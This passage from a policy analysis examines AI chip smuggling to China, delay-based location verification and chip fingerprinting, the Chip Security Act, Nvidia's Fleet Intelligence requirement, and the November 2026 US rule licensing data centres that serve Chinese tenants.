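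The Financial Times' figure of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips covers those months, and demand on the grey market seemed to ease once the ban ended. Banning the H20 may have driven buyers to smugglers, and allowing it again may have brought them back, but the figures aren't enough to establish this.

The reported $1 billion doesn't by itself show that sales rose during the ban, because nobody measured the same market before April. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 averages about 40,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, with more than 50,000 in the last quarter. Sales may well have risen, since the 2024 figures include an estimate of unobserved smuggling and the $1 billion does not. Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2025 doesn't settle the question, because it rests on the assumption that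 the largest vendors could sell more during the ban.

The supply of smuggled chips was changing at the same time. Nvidia's B200 was reaching the market, and the Financial Times found that it was the most sought-after smuggled chip and the easiest to get. The alleged Supermicro scheme, which began long before the H20 ban, was shipping heavily in late April and May. Some of its servers may be among those the newspaper counted. If so, part of the $1 billion came from orders unrelated to the H20.

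Smuggled chips were also a different product from the H20. Buyers in China paid roughly $82,000 for each H100-equivalent of computing power in H20s, but about $23,000 on the grey market. This comparison understates the H20's value for running models, because its fast memory makes it better at that than its raw speed suggests. Even so, buyers who mainly wanted to train models already had a reason to use smugglers before the ban. The buyers most likely to switch because of the ban were those who had been using H20s to run models.

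The evidence from after the ban is no clearer. China soon restricted H20 imports itself, so American permission to sell them didn't restore the earlier supply. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the grey market recovered when H20 sales failed to resume. The early fall in demand may only mean that buyers were waiting to see whether they could get H20s.

Weekly grey-market prices for a single model would have helped to separate the explanations. If buyers were leaving for the H20, the price and sales of smuggled B200s should both have fallen in July. If smugglers were running short of stock, sales should have fallen while the price rose.

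## Can a chip be tracked after it is sold?

A deposit deters diversion only if the owner has to prove where the chip is, while for a fine to work, someone has to discover that the chip has moved. Location verification means any method of checking where a chip is, including sending an inspector, watching through a camera, making the owner send the chip to an embassy, or sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Timing the reply is the cheapest method, but it works only on chips that are running and connected to a network, and it can't show who is using them.

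### Timing a reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. Before the sale, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures.
2. After the sale, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
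3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time t between sending the number and receiving the reply.
5. If signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than v × t / 2, because the signal had to go there and back.

The number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old reply. The signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place, unless someone has extracted the key.

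Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip sold to a Malaysian company replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur in 6 milliseconds. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 km. Radio links and some newer fibres are faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 900 km. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. The reply rules out China at either speed, but it doesn't rule out Singapore, which is about 300 km away.

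| Reply time | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance at light speed in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

Cables rarely run in a straight line, and the chip takes time to sign the number. Both delay the reply, and each extra millisecond adds at least 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the chips they check.

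An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is. A chip in Shenzhen, for example, can't get a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 6 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip, a congested network or an indirect cable route, so a regulator can use timing to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, but not to prove that it is in China. A workable rule would make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply and treat repeated failure as a reason to investigate.

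The landmarks also need protection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who took control of one could falsify its measurements. They recommend building many landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

### Tests on rented chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how well an ordinary cloud customer could check a rented chip's location without the provider's help or the maker's keys. In one test, they timed signals between a machine supposedly in Sofia and 30 public measuring points. The closest point could show only that the machine was within 3,168 km of it. The test ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world, but not Reykjavik.

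They got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. They used 168 of these devices to place an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named. They discarded one further device because it reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location. They used 167 devices to place a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations. The B200 result was more precise because the nearest device was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km. For the V100, the smallest limit was 298 km.

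An error of 270 km is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. For a chip in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, that error would be too large to rule out China, but 44 km would be small enough. Neither error is small enough to distinguish a chip in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore, which matters if a licence covers only one of the two countries.

The results come from machines whose owners weren't known to be hiding anything. Alpay and Alpay note that an owner could cut the power or refuse to run the test. Most of the false locations were also thousands of kilometres away, which made them easy to rule out. Still, the study establishes that the basic measurement works on current chips over the ordinary internet, at least when the owner cooperates.

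### Recognising a chip without its key

If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another device in a permitted country could use it to impersonate the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny physical differences left over from manufacturing. In the paper's test, the processing units on a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The physical differences affect the order in which the units finish, and that order serves as the fingerprint. The server sends a number that changes the details of each race, so the owner can't reuse an old result.

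They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the race ten times on each chip for each of two such numbers, 480 runs in total. For each chip and number, they registered eight runs and tried to match the other two to the right chip. Using a single run, they succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs, they succeeded 100 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent).

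Telling millions of chips apart would be much harder than telling 24 apart. Even if the single-run accuracy stayed the same, a check of a million chips would misidentify about 12,000. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint stays the same after someone ships the chip, restarts it or runs it at a different temperature, or that nobody could imitate the fingerprint.

The race also still takes too long to be useful for measuring distance. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent error in the server's estimate of the running time is 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal could travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. For now, a fingerprint would work better as an occasional check that a chip's key is still in the right chip.

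Alpay and Alpay developed a different fingerprint, based on how quickly each part of a chip reaches its memory. It barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and they could always use it to tell apart two chips of different models. That result doesn't show that the method could separate two chips of the same model, such as two H200s.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can't respond to a landmark until someone installs and connects it, so timing won't reveal that a smuggler has diverted it on the way to the buyer. US authorities have partly addressed this gap by hiding tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But those devices track the shipment rather than the chip, so they don't help once someone unpacks the chip.

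A regulator can notice a missing chip only if it has a list of the chips that should respond to location checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), an early proposal for delay-based checks, recommended a central chip registry for this reason. If a company has registered 1,000 chips and 900 respond from Malaysia, the regulator can use the registry to identify the 100 chips the company has to account for. Without a registry, the regulator would receive 900 valid responses and not know that any chips were missing.

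The US Bureau of Industry and Security has no registry of exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose one that would record the serial number and owner of every exported chip, and ideally every later re-export. They accept that some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate.

A deadline for the first reply would stop owners from claiming forever that their chips were in storage. If every chip had to answer within 60 days of delivery, the supposed buyer in the alleged Supermicro scheme would have had to connect its first servers in South-East Asia by then or explain the delay. Instead, more than two years passed before the Commerce Department's inspection, and the replicas staged for it could not have signed a challenge.

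A fast, signed reply would also be strong evidence for refunding a deposit. Such a reply is harder to fake than a casing or a label, so a regulator could set a smaller deposit and still deter diversion.

### Inspectors, cameras and couriers

An inspector at a data centre can open racks, check a random sample of serial numbers and see whether the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then requesting cryptographic proof of identity from a running chip. The main limit is staff. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had "only 11" officers doing such checks overseas, as reported in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. If each officer visited one site a week, they would make about 550 visits a year to cover chips and every other controlled product.

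Video checks reduce the need for auditors to travel. A regulator can install fixed cameras or have an employee carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives directions. Either kind of video could be faked, because AI can now generate convincing live footage. To make faking harder, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They would also give each fixed camera its own cryptographic key and place it in view of another camera. But even genuine video mostly shows casings and labels, which smugglers can copy.

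In a random return request, the regulator picks a chip by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff check the chip and send it back. The short deadline makes it hard for the owner to retrieve a chip from another country in time. If 37 per cent of a company's chips were missing, the share that Nvidia's inventory seemed to leave unexplained at Megaspeed, five random requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 2 per cent were missing, five requests would have a 10 per cent chance, and the regulator would need about 114 requests to reach 90 per cent.

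Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. The embassies would need more preparation, including secure storage and staff who could spot a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

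Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more sceptical about sending chips by post. In a comparison published in September 2026, they judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Mailed chips, video, satellite positioning, inventory software and locating a chip from the networks it connects to all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

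| Method | Main costs | Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | High | Yes |
| On-site inspections | Trained staff and travel | High | Yes |
| Random return requests | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | High | No |
| Video checks | Cameras, or staff time for guided walks | Medium | No |

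The disagreement over return requests comes partly from different standards. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could beat it. CSET wanted a method secure enough to satisfy a legal requirement on its own. Neither view is based on results from a return programme for AI chips, because nobody has run one.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timed replies and inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The cost estimates in the table make this plausible, since even the highest annual figure for landmarks would buy only about 45 servers at the price in the Earthmade case. But a method can find more chips per dollar than the alternative and still miss many. Feldgoise said timed replies have "serious limitations",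 and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

Timed replies from chips and physical inspections work best together. CSET's *Export Controls* page recommends using the replies with a small number of inspections. The replies can clear most chips cheaply, so inspectors can visit the owners whose chips don't respond.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore the technology, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later added it to its version of the annual defence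 bill, along with two other bills on chip exports.

Support grew in November as Nvidia came under scrutiny for its links to Megaspeed. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who was poised to become speaker in January, said he would work to keep the three bills in the final defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include them, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act wasn't yet law because Congress still had to release and pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

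The Act would also require chipmakers to tell the government when they have credible information that someone has diverted a chip. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

How well the Act worked would depend on which kinds of verification the Commerce Department accepted. The bill allows chips that send signals, site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Eastland describes the version going into the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". A smuggler who forges leases could also sign a false statement, and CSET judged that inventory software wasn't secure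 enough. If the department accepted the weakest of these options, exporters could comply with the Act without learning much about where their chips were.

BIS has already tried a similar requirement on a small scale. The AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, required some pre-approved data-centre operators to be able to show that their chips had not left the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named delay-based verification as one way to do this.

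### Is the technology untested?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course comply, but had never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

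There is other good evidence that timed replies can work. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which uses the delays between its servers and the chips. The tests on the B200 and V100 also worked. But the industry is right that nobody has published a test with millions of chips, or one in which skilled smugglers tried to defeat the system.

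The Commerce Department could deal with this uncertainty by starting with a few countries and paying outside teams to look for weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even imperfect information would help BIS decide which companies to investigate with its limited staff. Too many false alarms would make that choice harder. If 1 per cent of ten million chips that had not been smuggled failed to respond, BIS would have 100,000 chips to ask about, so it would need to focus on companies with many unresponsive chips and ignore isolated failures.

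### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

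Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the optional version was unlikely to stop smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could refuse to install it. Making it compulsory for neoclouds removes that choice for them, but may not cover a front company that buys through a reseller and claims to run its own data centre.

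Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000, so the programme would have to grow a great deal to cover most of the chips at risk. The software supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that only the two newer generations can provide cryptographic proof of identity. For an H100, Nvidia would have to rely more on data from the customer's own server.

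Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts or which chip generations it covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The company also hasn't explained how audits will establish a chip's location. If Nvidia uses its own servers to time a chip's replies, the result could meet CSET's standard. If it mainly collects addresses and inventory data from the customer, a dishonest customer could supply false information.

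TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed a penalty for refusing. Nvidia could stop selling to a company that refuses, but that would matter less to a company set up for one large order than to a neocloud that needs new chips every year. With one-time buyers, Fleet Intelligence would be most useful for comparing its list of active chips with Nvidia's sales records to look for sold chips that never appeared on the list.

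### Fears of surveillance and shutdown

If a chip reports its location to an American company, foreign customers may worry that it could also report what they are doing or be shut down on American orders. China has raised this concern publicly. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20. The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts.

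A location system needs to collect only that a particular chip is running and roughly how far it is from a landmark, not the customer's data or programs. Fleet Intelligence collects considerably more, including how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how much data moves through its memory. Jacobs reports that the program is open source and that customers can audit it to check what it sends. They would still be giving a supplier a detailed record of their operations, so the fear of surveillance is more reasonable for this tool than for timed replies alone.

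Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip or change how it works, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't require chipmakers to add that ability. Under one clause, nobody may interpret the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes this clause but overstates it by claiming that the bill forbids kill switches.

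Critics also worry that buyers will choose Chinese chips to avoid being tracked. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if it was meant to preserve America's lead in AI. The Center for AI Safety predicts instead that the United States could safely approve more exports if it could check where chips went. Both effects could occur, but buyers have few good alternatives while Nvidia's chips are far ahead and Huawei's are in short supply. If that changed, Villasenor's concern would be more serious.

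### Licences to operate a chip

A regulator that finds a smuggled chip in Shenzhen usually can't get it back. According to Infobae, Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027, under which anyone running an advanced chip would need a licence and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This goes further than location verification because it could make a diverted chip useless to its new owner. Foster made a similar suggestion in 2025, when PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* described his plan for chips that might not start in a restricted country.

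Such a licence would reduce the price that smugglers could charge. Suppose a permitted buyer pays $30,000 for a chip, and a restricted buyer would pay $60,000 to use it for four years. If the licence ran out 30 days after the chip arrived and the new owner couldn't renew it, the restricted buyer would get only about 2 per cent of that use. It might then offer a few thousand dollars, which is less than the $30,000 the chip originally cost.

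Even a one-year licence could be enough, because chips become outdated quickly. At the failure and improvement rates assumed earlier (5 and 35 per cent a year), the first year accounts for about 41 per cent of a chip's value over four years. The restricted buyer would pay about $25,000 for that year, which is less than the chip's normal price. Longer licences would make honest users less dependent on a renewal service that might fail, but would offer less protection if restricted buyers became willing to pay much more than $60,000.

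Operating licences would bring back the fear of a kill switch, this time with good reason. A fault at the licensing service could stop thousands of lawful users from running their chips, and a government could withdraw licences during a trade dispute. Smugglers would also have a strong incentive to break the licence check, since a chip that ran without a licence would be worth far more. The check wouldn't affect chips already in China unless their makers could update them.

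### Who is using the chip

Location tracking cannot identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be providing cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, so better tracking could stop a restricted company from buying smuggled chips without stopping it from renting chips abroad.

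## Can rules reach compute that is rented rather than owned?

When a company rents chips, the cloud provider may be the only other party that knows about it. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to use what providers know, through a new rule that requires chip sellers to find out whom their data-centre customers serve. Some data centres now also need a licence to keep serving Chinese tenants.

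### What a cloud provider can see

Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 500 H100s in Johor for three months. The provider knows the name on the contract, the account that pays, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use. It can also measure the machines' electricity use and network traffic. A training run usually keeps hundreds of chips busy together for weeks, while the load on a service that answers users' questions varies with the time of day. The provider could often use these patterns to guess whether it was hosting a training run or a service, but not what the model was for.

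The provider could learn more by reading the customer's data, but contracts usually forbid that. Many customers rent whole servers and install their own software. An H100 can also encrypt a customer's work while it runs, so the provider's staff can't read it.

The customer named on a cloud rental contract may be a middleman. A start-up could rent chips for a Chinese company, or it could train a model itself and send the trained model to China. Each party knows only part of the arrangement.

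| Party | Usually knows | Often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Which company rents the space and how much power it uses | Who uses the chips |
| Owner of the chips | Its direct customer's name, payments, chips and hours | What the work is, or whom the customer is working for |
| Reseller of computing time | The next customer's name and payments | What the work is, or who owns that customer |
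| Developer | What it is training and for whom | Who else will eventually get the model |

In Johor, data centre buildings and the chips inside them often have different owners. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that operators who provide only the physical infrastructure may have "limited visibility" of the final users. He adds that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

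### Cloud providers as intermediary regulators

To fight money laundering, governments already require banks to identify their customers, report suspicious payments and sometimes freeze accounts. A cloud provider could do much the same for compute, because it has the billing records, deals with a customer for months at a time, and can stop the service within minutes. A regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise than if it tried to watch every customer.

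The arrangement is weak because the tenant pays the provider. A small provider that rents 40 per cent of its chips to one Chinese company might not survive losing that customer, so it has little reason to ask who is behind a new Singaporean customer that wants the same chips. Some providers, such as Megaspeed, are themselves under suspicion. But the United States has leverage over foreign providers because they need new American-designed chips every year or two.

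In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers run identification programmes for foreign customers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, replied that the rule would make American companies less competitive and that there was no evidence such programmes would achieve their purposes. The second objection has some merit against a rule that requires only a name and address, because front companies pass simple identity checks. It has less merit against checks on ownership and payments, which could have exposed several of the front companies in the smuggling cases.

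### The licence for data centres with Chinese tenants

The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

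BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not formally a ban. But no licence exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise. A company also can't avoid the licence requirement by building American chips into a foreign product, although US export law often exempts foreign goods that contain only a little American technology.

The rule also covers compute that a provider supplies "for" a Chinese company through someone else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which extends the requirement to customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. The Singaporean start-up's 500 rented H100s total about 8 million TPP, which does not exceed the threshold on its own. But if the supplier had reason to know that the start-up was training a model for a Chinese company, those chips would count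 towards the data centre's total.

"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, which must show whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review (2026) describes this as due diligence "two layers deep" and reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

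Under that presumption, a supplier gains nothing by not asking who a data centre's customers are, but the data centre can still lie. A convincing false customer list would protect the supplier, as a convincing front company does in an ordinary sale. BIS can partly make up for this by telling a supplier in writing that a particular customer is too risky to serve without a licence.

### When a data centre changes tenants

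Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 2,000 B200s to serve a local bank. The bank leaves after a year, and the centre wants to rent the chips to Alibaba. The chips total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Although no chip moves, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the data centre needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement.

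If a data centre was already providing "significant" compute to companies from the listed countries before the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant", though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the word to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings if the buildings are linked, even only digitally, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping compute for customers from the listed countries separate from compute for other customers.

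### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products to show shoppers or which videos to show social media users. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

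This exception spares Chinese shopping and video companies from moving a large part of their ordinary business. It also depends on how the customer uses the chips, which is what a provider is least able to check. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that can't read its customer's work can judge only by the customer's word and the pattern of use. A recommender should be busiest when people are watching, so a provider would have reason to question a cluster that ran at full power around the clock. A company could still hide a modest training job inside a very large recommender cluster.

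### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within these five countries, whatever the buyer will use them for. BIS considers these countries to have a higher risk of diversion and can add others. When it reviews an application, it will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

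A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from the country licence if the supplier files monthly reports. According to another summary in the National Law Review (2026), the reports cover the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a country licence, but the rule on Chinese tenants still applies to it. If it rented 1,000 of its H100s there to Tencent, it would need the same licence as a Malaysian competitor.

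Under the rule, the US Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) equals 750 H100s at a round 16,000 TPP per chip. National Law Review puts it at 758 H100s, using a slightly lower TPP for each chip. Exceeding the threshold takes 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

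On 16-bit numbers an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that, 750 of them working for 90 days would perform:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, could bring it to roughly half, and a longer rental would bring it closer to the threshold.

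| Compute rented by one Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP at any one centre? | Work done at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s for one hour | Yes | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 750 H100s for 90 days | No | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 750 H100s for a year | No | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 700 H100s at each of five unrelated centres for 90 days | No | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Taken literally, the threshold covers only the first rental in the table, though the last uses about 10,000 times as much computation. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this. BIS may have preferred a limit on speed because a supplier has to judge the sale before anyone knows how many hours a tenant will want.

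The threshold applies to customers' combined rentals at each data centre, even if one customer rents from several. If ten Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s in the same building, the operator is over the limit at 800, even though none of them could do much with its share. A single company that rents 700 in each of five buildings has 3,500 but doesn't exceed the limit, as long as the buildings aren't linked.

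### Adding up rentals across providers

BIS could argue that a customer who connects clusters rented from five providers has turned them into linked data centres. But each provider would see only an ordinary tenant sending data over the internet, and none would know about the other four. A company that only wants to run a finished model for its users doesn't need to connect the clusters.

To catch this, somebody has to combine the providers' records. For each large rental the regulator would need:

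- the customer and its ultimate parent, with company registration numbers so that different spellings and subsidiaries match;
- the site, the type and number of chips, and how they are networked;
- the dates on which the rental starts and ends; and
- for a reseller, the same details about the next customer.

With these four entries, a regulator could calculate how much TPP each parent company had available on any day, and multiply by time to estimate the most work it could have done. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists similar questions, such as who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is involved, but for each company to ask about its own customers. The monthly reports to BIS don't provide this information either, because they record chip shipments but not who rents the chips afterwards.

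A register of rentals could leave out small customers, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. If providers reported only rentals of 100 H100s or more, a company that wanted to exceed the US threshold unseen would have to rent up to 99 chips from each of at least eight providers, none of which knew about the others. With a reporting floor of ten chips, it would need 85 providers. A lower floor makes splitting more tedious, but providers would also have to report far more information about harmless customers.

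If the eight rentals went through eight shell companies with no visible connection, the register would list them as eight small customers instead of adding them together. Payment records might reveal a common source of money, which is a good reason to include the paying account in the reports. Foreign providers would also have to agree to give a government their customer lists, and many would object to sending them to Washington. Host governments could collect the lists and pass on only the names of parent companies whose total exceeded the limit, but a company that stayed under the limit in each of several countries would go undetected unless those governments combined their records.

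### Auditing provisioned compute

A provider can leave a customer off its list. An audit of provisioned compute looks for such omissions by comparing the chips a provider has installed with the chips it says it has assigned to customers. The provider's records must account for every hour of the day for each chip, as customer use, the provider's own use, repair time or idle time.

A provider with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to offer in a 30-day month. If it recorded 5 million as billed to customers, 1 million as idle and 500,000 as under repair, 700,000 are unaccounted for. That equals 972 chips running all month, enough for a hidden tenant to exceed the US threshold.

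A dishonest provider would record the missing hours as idle. An auditor could check this against the electricity meter, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. The provider might instead record the hours under the name of a real, colluding customer. The auditor would then have to ask randomly chosen customers for invoices and evidence that they had used the compute they paid for. None of these checks requires anyone to read a customer's data, which should make them easier for providers to accept.

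### Was rental already illegal?

For years BIS told companies that its rules didn't cover computing services. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

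BIS now maintains that some of this rental has been illegal since 2023. Its rule of that year required a licence for chips sent to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the preamble to its new rule, BIS says this phrase always covered chips whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was such a company, meaning one that used more than half of the data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

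Many companies had believed they were obeying the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review is blunter in questioning whether the rule always had the meaning BIS now gives it, noting that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing services and that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited them. BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but a company that read those words alongside the older guidance had good reason to interpret them differently.

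The old and new tests also catch different data centres. The examples below assume that each centre has one Chinese tenant.

| H100s at the centre | Chinese tenant's share | Covered by BIS's reading of the 2023 rule? | Above the 2026 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% (300 chips) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 5% (500 chips) | No | No |
| 10,000 | 49% (4,900 chips) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60% (6,000 chips) | Yes | Yes |

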